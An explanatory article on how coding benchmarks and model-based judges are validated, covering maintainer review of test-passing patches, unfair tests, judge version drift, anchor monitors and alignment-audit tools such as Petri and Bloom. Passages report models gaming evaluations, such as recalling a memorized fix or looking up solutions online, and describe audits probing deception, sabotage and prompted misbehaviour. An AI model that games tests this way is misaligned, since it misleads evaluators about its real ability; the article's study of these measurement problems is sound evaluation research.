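OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

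A project's maintainers, who decide which patches to merge, also care whether a patch follows the project's conventions and whether other people can read and change it. Requiring their approval narrows the criterion. If the tests remain the grader, a patch that works but is badly written will still pass, and that result becomes a false positive.

### What maintainers rejected

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR measured how often this happens. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, and 265 of those patches had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests,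 which favoured the models.

The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. On average, the models' solve rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

To measure the inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Without this adjustment, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 35 points.

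Dividing by 0.68 is the usual correction for grader error in the special case where maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score between 42% and 62%.

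Some of the rejected human patches may also have had real faults, or fallen short of standards that had risen since the project merged them. But the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR used that lower threshold to score the models, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so these differences may reflect how strict individual maintainers are as much as the projects themselves.

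The maintainers' reasons show which rejections come from the new criterion. A patch that doesn't fix the issue or breaks other code should have failed even under the old criterion, which required only that the code work. If a patch works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions, passing it is an error only under the new criterion. METR found both kinds of rejection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without doing what the issue required.

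Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tests, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Most of the additional patches that passed the tests worked but fell short on code quality.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The models are also more than a year old, so the share of rejected patches may differ for current models.

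### Correct patches that the tests reject

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI had reported two weeks earlier that 59.4% of the problems it audited had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

The two samples were very different. OpenAI chose the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. Unfair tests make a problem hard to solve, so this selection would contain far more unfair tests than a random sample. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. If the engineers were right, the true share is at least that high, and it could be higher because nobody audited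 the other 362 problems.

| Type of flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original patch fixed three issues, and the description covers one |
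| Other | 5.1% | – |

The audit also counted problems rather than patches, so a problem with a narrow test counts as flawed even if some correct patches pass by choosing the expected name. The engineers looked for tests that reject working code, whereas a patch entered METR's count only if METR's maintainers were willing to merge it. A working but untidy patch that failed an unfair test would therefore support OpenAI's finding without adding to METR's count.

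METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one issue in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. The findings therefore do not contradict each other. However, METR based its assumption partly on the belief that earlier human screening had removed most of the unfair tests, and the audit weakens that reason.

If the tests reject more good patches than METR assumed, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' merge rate is smaller than METR reported. Suppose 60 of 100 patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge 30 of those. If maintainers would also merge 4 of the 40 that failed, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 26. To close the gap, they would have to merge 30 of the 40 failed patches, so METR's main result probably holds.

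Unfair tests also reward models for having memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

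### Writing the maintainer's criterion down

Asking maintainers to review every patch would be slow and expensive. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write their criteria in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The grader combines several methods:

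| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the patch works | Runs tests on it |
| Whether it works, when solutions can differ in form | A language model adapts the tests or the code to fit each other, then the tests run |
| Whether it meets build and style rules, and breaks nothing | Runs the project's own commands |
| Whether the target model's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
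| Whether it changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a judge |
| Code quality | A judge compares the patch with a written criterion |

Adapting the tests addresses the narrow tests in OpenAI's audit. If a correct patch gives a function an unexpected name, the language model can change the name in the test and leave the rest alone. But the model may change too much and hide a real fault. Adaptation also cannot fix a wide test, because the patch lacks the behaviour the test checks.

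Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted total of the criteria they meet. In one task, the model has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, so a test of the program's behaviour would accept the patch, but it fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

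One mistaken verdict on a blocker can reduce a good patch's score to zero. If a task had ten blockers and the grader wrongly failed a good patch on each 2% of the time, independently, about 18% of good patches would score zero. A mistake on a non-blocker would remove only that criterion's share of the points.

Lu and colleagues look for grader errors while they build each task. The task's author checks for false positives by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or lazy patch, then checks for false negatives by writing a valid patch that differs from the reference solution. The author also writes four patches of differing quality to check that the scores distinguish them.

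The announcement's best-known figure is an 81% reduction in errors, but its meaning is unclear. In one place, Lu and colleagues describe it as a lower false-positive rate than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In another, they describe it as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. They say it comes from an analysis of agents' work but do not explain who decided which verdicts were wrong. Cognition made the comparison itself, and a relative reduction does not show how many errors remain, since an 81% cut would lower a 10% error rate to 1.9% and a 30% error rate to 5.7%.

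The error count also depends on which criterion Cognition used. SWE-Bench Pro tests only whether code works, so accepting a working but untidy patch is an error only by FrontierCode's standard. A more direct check would repeat METR's procedure and have maintainers who did not write the rubric review passing and failing patches without knowing which were which. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the patches their own projects had merged, so a rubric by one maintainer may partly reflect that person's taste.

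### FrontierCode 2.0

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Cognition has since revised the criteria to give zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution. Because this rule concerns how the model produced the patch, two identical patches can now receive different scores.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, made larger changes. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1. Scores fell for every model listed under both versions:

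| Target model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

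The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so these scores cannot show how much of the drop comes from stricter grading. Evaluators could find out by regrading saved patches from the old tasks under the new criteria.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a developer should infer. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, a thorough patch fixes both. Requiring the second fix comes close to what OpenAI called a wide test and counted as a flaw. The difference is whether the requirement can be inferred. A developer who reads the code could find the second copy of the bug, but no one could tell from the description of one issue that the tests would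 cover two others. In less clear cases, experts could reasonably disagree about whether a failed patch was incomplete or the grader was unfair.

Code that a project has already merged can also be unreliable as an answer key. The reference solution differs from the project's own patch in 80% of version 2.0 tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's reviewers often found that the original patches had missed unusual cases, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one of them.

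### Revising the definition of a wrong program

Adding tests is another way to make a grader stricter, but a program that fails the added tests is not necessarily wrong. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined this with MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 more tests per exercise. Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with the original tests as the grader, and collected all 2,821 programs that passed those tests but failed the added ones.

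Two early attempts to label such programs by sampling went badly. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts turned out to depend on peculiarities of the tests. In the second, 6 of the 20 programs labelled wrong had to be relabelled after a closer look. Zhang then classified all 2,821 under written rules that excuse a program in four situations:

- The additional tests reject correct code.
- A test uses an input that the exercise rules out.
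- The program follows a different convention from the reference solution.
- The program hits a limit on time or other resources.

The share of programs counted as wrong fell as Zhang found more cases like these and added them to the rules. The last column of the table shows what each definition would imply about the original tests. It assumes that 15.3% of the programs those tests accept fail the additional tests, as in Zhang's samples from the untrained model, and that programs passing both sets of tests are correct.

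| Definition of a wrong program | Share of the 2,821 | Number of programs | Implied precision of the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the additional tests | 100% | 2,821 | 84.7% |
| Earliest written rules | 68.84% | 1,942 | 89.5% |
| Revised rules | 59.91% | 1,690 | 90.8% |
| Final rules | 47.57% | 1,342 | 92.7% |

Between the earliest rules and the final ones, 600 programs stopped counting as wrong, although the programs and their test results stayed the same. An evaluator who assumed the additional tests were always right would have estimated the original tests' error rate among accepted programs at about twice the final figure.

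Each revision could only excuse more programs, which worked against the paper's argument that the original tests reward faulty code, so Zhang trusts the final figure more. Revising in only one direction protects against exaggeration, but it cannot correct an excuse that is too generous or show that further review would find no more excuses. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found shares of 45.37% and 62.78%. The higher figure comes from the model whose programs were audited least thoroughly, so more review might lower it.

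The result also depends on how one averages. The share of wrong programs is 47.57% when averaged over programs but 80.8% when averaged over exercises. A few exercises must therefore have produced many of the excused programs, which also explains the wide 95% interval around the main figure, from 36.4% to 60.5%. Zhang reports that alternative calculations stay within two points of 47.57%, but the paper's own table includes the 80.8% figure.

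A judge that reads the code could in principle catch faults that the tests miss. Zhang asked judges to rate programs without running them, and measured how often a judge rated a correct program above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 89% on programs by small models, but only 62% on its own programs. When it and another judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, each rated both their own programs and the other's, all four results fell between 59% and 64%, so the lower score was apparently not due to DeepSeek-V4-Pro favouring its own work.

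The stronger models' mistakes were probably harder to see, so a judge that is good at catching a weak model's bugs may miss many of a strong model's. This supports FrontierCode's practice of running tests wherever a program can check the behaviour and leaving judges to assess qualities such as readability.

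## Replacing the judge while the rubric stays the same

Evaluators eventually have to replace their judges, because developers release better models and retire old ones. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models by their combined results on several benchmarks, replaced the judges for three of those benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna. One of the judges it replaced was GPT-4o. Most models' overall scores moved by less than a point, and the largest change was a gain of 2.7 points, although the same update revised a fourth benchmark.

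Old and new judges can score individual responses differently even when the average score changes little. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three judges score the same research proposals with the same prompt. They distinguish three ways a replacement can change scores, only one of which evaluators can correct by adjusting the numbers.

### A shifted scale, a changed order and lost resolution

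Zhang and Yang model a judge as a formula. The judge assesses a text x on several criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty, and combines the assessments into a score:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the list of assessments, w is the weight of each criterion, b is a constant offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A new judge can differ in b, w or g.

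Suppose the old judge averages the scores on two criteria. The last three columns show what happens if a new judge adds one point to every score, raises the weight of soundness from 50% to 80%, or gives every proposal the same score.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.2 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4.8 | 7 |
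| C | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6.4 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 | 7 |

Recalibration means applying one formula to all the scores. It works for the shifted scale, where subtracting 1 from each new score gives the old one, but it fails when the weights change. The old judge gave both A and B a 6, while the new one gives them 7.2 and 4.8, and no formula can turn a 6 into both. A has also overtaken C, and an increasing formula can't change the order of the scores. In the last column, the new scores no longer indicate which proposal is better, so recalibrating them can't help.

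Zhang and Yang prove the general version. If the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, some increasing formula converts each old score into the new one. Otherwise, if the proposals are varied enough, the new judge reverses the order of at least one pair of proposals.

### Three judges and their successors

The 348 proposals came from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Ho and colleagues extracted hypotheses and experimental plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and left out the results. The conference reviewers' soundness scores serve as labels, though only approximate ones, because the reviewers had read the whole papers.

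Zhang and Yang set aside 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed, and used the rest to check whether the anchors were representative. They settled on their main analyses before collecting the scores. The table gives changes in the average score in standard deviations.

| Judge | Change on anchors | Change on other proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed | Same, when one version scored twice (old, new) |
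|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 24%, 29% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 24%, 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 38%, 3% |

Switching to the new version of Qwen mostly shifted the scale, raising scores by roughly half a point. Much of the turnover in the top 30% would have happened without a new judge, since either version changed about a quarter of its own selection when it scored the proposals again. Zhang and Yang note that the best linear formula removed less than 8% of the spread in how far individual proposals' scores moved. For Qwen, though, most of that spread is random noise, which no formula could remove. When both versions scored everything a second time, the score changes between versions had a correlation of only 0.25 across the two rounds.

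For Gemma the same correlation was 0.81, so the new version did treat individual proposals differently. Its average shift on the other proposals could be zero, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.26, but that average combines large shifts in both directions. Compared with its predecessor, the new Gemma scored the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower and those they had rated highest 0.43 higher. Zhang and Yang treat this pattern as a sign of a changed order, but a judge could also produce it by keeping the same order and spreading its scores further apart. The rankings are better evidence of a changed order, because Kendall's tau was 0.51 between the two versions and at least 0.70 when either version scored the proposals twice.

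A change in ranking can also be an improvement. The new Gemma's scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Even so, its scores cannot go in the same ranking as the old judge's.

The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could no longer distinguish most of them. An evaluator who looked only at the average score would have concluded only that the judge had become more lenient. With so many ties, the top 30% depends mostly on how the evaluator breaks them, and choosing 30% of the proposals at random would have replaced about 70% of the old selection. The turnover figures are also rough, since the paper gives a range of 37% to 59% for the three pairs in its main results but 34% to 52% in its appendix.

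Mistral was still processing the proposals' content. Its explanations were specific to each proposal, and when prompted only to list defects, it listed slightly more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones. It failed when converting an assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, while changing the randomness of the output made little difference. Mistral used the scale normally when scoring 48 pieces of code. Evaluators therefore have to test a judge with the prompt and the kind of text they will use.

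These results contradict the common expectation that newer judges are stricter, and newer judges are not reliably more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses, and ran 18 tests comparing a judge with the next larger or newer one. Only two tests showed a clear gain in accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons, and both involved the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one. Successive releases in the MiniMax family never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. Verdicts can still change when accuracy does not, because a new judge may correct 50 of its predecessor's mistakes and make 50 new ones.

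### Why identical facts did not close the gap

A new judge might give different scores because it knows more about the research area. If so, giving both judges the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma on 128 proposals, using short lists of facts that another model had prepared.

The gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. As a control, the judges received lists of general background with no information about the particular proposal. These narrowed the gap by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, more than the real facts did. The small effect therefore seems to come from adding any list to the prompt.

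The published example suggests why the facts had so little effect. It mostly restates the proposal's plans, such as which datasets to use, and both judges had already read those. Two judges can agree about which datasets will be used and still disagree about whether they are adequate, or about how many points to deduct if they are not.

The experiment does not rule out every difference in knowledge. Zhang and Yang deliberately kept evaluations out of the lists, which covered only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers identified. Lists of defects, which covered 29%, reduced Qwen's gap, but a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect. Nobody has tested whether facts chosen by experts would do better.

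A later analysis suggests that the old and new judges often responded to different things in the same proposal. Another model compared their explanations for proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point, and classified them as the same in substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No person checked these classifications. If they are right, the formula above is too simple, because it assumes that both versions make the same assessments and differ only in how they combine them.

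### Calibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before using it, which takes about 200 calls. The test asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge still tell texts apart? | More than half of its scores are identical, or its scores for sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
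| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's repeated rankings do | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Do verdicts at the pass mark change? | More than 10% of anchors move across it | Calibrate on the anchors |

Zhang and Yang formalised the thresholds after seeing data from the three pairs, so those pairs cannot validate the thresholds. They then applied fixed thresholds to two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so the rule recommended calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed the pass mark, which calibration reduced to 19%. The rule also recommended calibration for a pair of DeepSeek models in which the second was more lenient, but nobody checked the result on more proposals.

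However, these two tests used only the thresholds for the first and third questions. The GPT pair should have been rescored under the second question's criterion, because Kendall's tau on the anchors was 0.85 between the versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 when each version repeated its own scoring. Qwen and Gemma also fail this criterion. No pair with published repeat runs would qualify for calibration under the full procedure as written, because any reordering beyond random noise counts as too much.

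A more useful rule would account for how evaluators will use the scores. A little reordering may not matter if they only need to know which proposals pass. If they select the top 30%, calibrating the scores with an increasing formula cannot help, because it does not change the ranking.

Rescoring is often affordable if evaluators have kept the target models' responses. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes a version number that goes up with any change that affects results, including changes to the scoring logic, to show when old and new results are no longer comparable. Evaluators can then run older models on the new version or test new models on the old one, but the second option works only while the old judge is still available.

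The anchors also have to resemble the texts the judge will score. These anchors overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT's. About 24 anchors were enough to classify a working judge if they included both sound and flawed examples. When eight were chosen at random, sound and flawed anchors could not be compared in 62% of draws.

### Essay judges with similar correlations and different scores

Many validation studies report how well a judge's scores correlate with people's, but correlation doesn't show whether the judge's scale has shifted. Sunkavalli (2026) measured both correlation and shifts in scale in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit. Twelve judges used the same rubric to score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, from 0 to 1,000.

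The judges' correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a gap of 219 points. Correlation doesn't measure this gap, because adding 100 points to every score a judge gives leaves its correlation unchanged.

The human scores came from online correction services that do not identify their graders, so these scores cannot establish which judge was right. The 219-point difference between judges does not depend on the human scores, because every judge scored the same essays. On a set of English essays, two trained people's scores differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the spread among the judges was 15% to 33%.

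Five comparisons between older and newer models on the Brazilian essays all showed a shift:

| Judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest change, from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, is 13% of the scale. A school that switched models between two year groups could have mistaken the drop in scores for a steep decline in writing. Sonnet had become more lenient in the previous update, so one change does not predict the next.

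Judges' agreement with people, measured with weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli had predicted that judges would become stricter or more lenient while agreement stayed the same. Evaluators who track agreement may therefore notice that a judge has changed, but they won't learn whether its scores rose or fell, or by how much.

Calibration helped with the average but left many individual errors. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays in the sample passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. After Sunkavalli corrected Nova Lite's average using 100 human-scored essays, that share fell to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

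Sunkavalli also tested a simple monitor, in which the old and new judges score the same 20 essays and a statistical test checks whether the average difference is zero. It would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The exception was the 19-point change in Opus, which would take about 100 essays to detect reliably. The difference between two versions varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points, which is small compared with a 133-point shift but not with a 19-point one. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the study and ran it on shifts already known, so the results can guide the choice of sample size but don't show how well the monitor would work in use.

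### Changes that a provider does not announce

If evaluators don't know when a judge has changed, they have to keep regrading a fixed set of human-labelled anchors. *Who Drifted* tests this method in simulations of a service that a judge scores continuously, where a fall in scores could mean worse responses or a stricter judge.

How reliably a monitor detects a new judge depends heavily on how many anchors it has and how often it regrades them. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 new items, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one regraded for every five items, it detected the change in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 on a second dataset. Having too few anchors can also lead evaluators to mistake a change in the judge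 for a change in the service. When the simulated judge became much stricter, the sparser monitor attributed the drop in scores to the service in 48 of 60 runs, because the service's scores set off an alarm before the anchors did.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, because each run of a standard test is another chance for one. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulations in which nothing had changed when it was rerun after every regraded anchor.

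*Who Drifted* avoids this with a betting method. An imaginary stake starts at 1, grows when the gap between an anchor's score and its human label shifts from its usual value in the predicted direction, and shrinks otherwise. If the judge has not changed, the expected stake stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alarm is at most 1%. The monitor runs ten bets, two for each of five scoring criteria (one in each direction), which limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10% however long it runs. The false alarm rate in the simulations was about 3%.

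The people who label anchors can change their standards too. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had 63 researchers repeatedly rate one unchanged research idea alongside AI-generated ideas, and it cautions against treating a single round of ratings as permanent truth. This drift doesn't affect a monitor whose labels are frozen, but evaluators who collect new labels when they replace a judge could mistake a change in the labelers' standards for a change in the model.

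Evaluators also need to save the old judge's anchor scores while that judge is still available. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4. The model had already scored all the Brazilian essays but none of the English ones, so Sunkavalli could not compare it with the next version on the English essays.

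## How graders of model behaviour are validated

Anchor sets need fixed responses, which automated alignment audits for behaviours such as deception and sabotage usually lack. In these audits, one model plays the user and adapts to the target model's responses, so each run produces new conversations for the judge to grade. An audit's result can be wrong even if the judge grades every conversation correctly, because the questioning may not bring out the behaviour.

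### One model probes and another grades

Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. Each audit starts from a seed, a short description of a situation to test, such as sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. A model called the auditor invents the user, writes a system prompt for the model being tested (the target) and talks with it for up to 30 turns by default. The auditor also simulates the results of any tools the target uses and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, with a written justification citing specific messages.

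Petri explores many behaviours at once. Bloom, a related tool from Anthropic, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain, it works in four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes an account of what to look for.
2. A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
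3. An auditor plays out each scenario with the target.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Researchers can now run Bloom's scenarios through Petri's framework, but the validation figures below come from Bloom's original release.

When researchers redefine a behaviour in a tool such as Bloom, the scenarios and conversations change along with the judge's verdicts. If they expand "deception" to include misleading omissions, for example, regrading the saved transcripts would not be enough, because the old scenarios gave the target model few opportunities to mislead by omission.

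### Comparing the judge with people

Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 judges score them. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means both rank the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved both models' results.

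Forty transcripts are few for 12 behaviours. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92, and with only three or four transcripts per behaviour, a judge could misread one behaviour completely without lowering the overall correlation much. As with the essay judges, the correlation would also stay the same if a judge scored every transcript one point too high, but transcripts that deserved a 6 would then count as showing the behaviour.

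Opus 4.1, the judge, agreed with the human labellers most consistently on low scores (1 to 3) and high scores (7 to 10), which suits a cutoff of 7. If an evaluator later lowers the cutoff to 5 to count milder cases, the result will depend on the middle scores, where agreement was weaker. The human scores would still be valid, but the judge would be less accurate at the new cutoff.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, some generated with Bloom and Petri. Each scenario has written criteria for passing and failing. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, marks which criteria apply and gives a score from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more is a pass. To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 scenarios under the same rubric.

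| Comparison of the judge with people | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.84 |
| Average difference in score | 0.54 points |
| Same category (pass, borderline or fail) | 70% |
| Agreement on which pass criteria applied (F1) | 0.69 |
| Agreement on which fail criteria applied (F1) | 0.11 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

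For the pass criteria, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.63. For the fail criteria, F1 was 0.11, so the judge and the human majority seldom identified the same fault, even though their scores were usually close. Petrova and Burden suggest that ambiguous criteria or the labelling interface may have contributed to this disagreement.

A model-based grader may match human scores for the wrong reasons, and then stop matching them when the criteria change. Suppose a scenario has two fail criteria, giving in to pressure and hiding an error, and the benchmark's maintainers drop the second. Responses that failed only for hiding an error should now pass, but a grader that had wrongly failed them for giving in to pressure would still fail them. Validation that compared only scores would have missed this mistake, because the grader's original scores matched the human ones.

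The 50 scenarios were also a small and unusual sample. Petrova and Burden selected them by the judge's own scores, and 30 had a score of 3 or 4. This made the test harder, so agreement may be higher across the whole benchmark. But the judge had given a failing grade in only eight of the scenarios, too few to estimate how often it wrongly fails a model.

Human labels also depend on how the labellers read the criterion. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had judges check models' responses against the rules that AI developers publish for their own models. Under one OpenAI rule, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also avoid prescribing a solution and give only generic advice. In one published example, the judges marked several models non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR.

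Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the rule's narrow wording rather than its purpose. A labeller who applied the wording literally would have agreed with the judges, while one who considered the purpose would have disagreed. If OpenAI rewrote the rule to allow first-aid instructions, the correct verdict would change, so researchers could not use the old labels to check whether the judges had adapted.

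### Raw agreement and kappa

The 70% agreement on categories includes agreement by chance. If both the judge and the people had put 50% of the scenarios in the pass category, 30% in borderline and 20% in fail, they would have agreed on 38% of them by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.52.

*Reliability without Validity* reports a much larger difference between raw agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two responses, kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%.

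Chance agreement explains less than half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. When two verdicts are equally common, kappa equals twice the raw agreement, minus one, which would be 0.70 for Gemini. The other 19 points probably come from ties. MT-Bench's human labellers could call two responses equally good, and the paper's raw agreement leaves out those comparisons. Its kappa values are so low that they must have been calculated with ties included. Picking a winner where people saw a tie therefore lowers a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points.

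Kappa is the better measure of how well a judge discriminates, but readers can compare it with a raw agreement rate only if both cover the same items. A judge that does well on one task may also do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Similarly, a judge validated on sycophancy may be unreliable on sabotage.

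### Testing models that should differ

Comparing a judge with people does not test the auditor. Gupta and colleagues tested the whole of Bloom by running it on pairs of models that should behave differently. They used a system prompt to instruct Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 to act out one of ten quirks. They then ran 50 conversations with that version and 50 with the ordinary model, and repeated the experiment three times. Neither the auditor nor the judge saw the system prompt.

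Bloom clearly separated the ordinary and altered versions of the model for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect.

The altered models were prompted to misbehave and had not learned to do so in training. Behaviour learned in training may be subtler and harder to bring out, so Bloom might do worse on models that acquired it that way.

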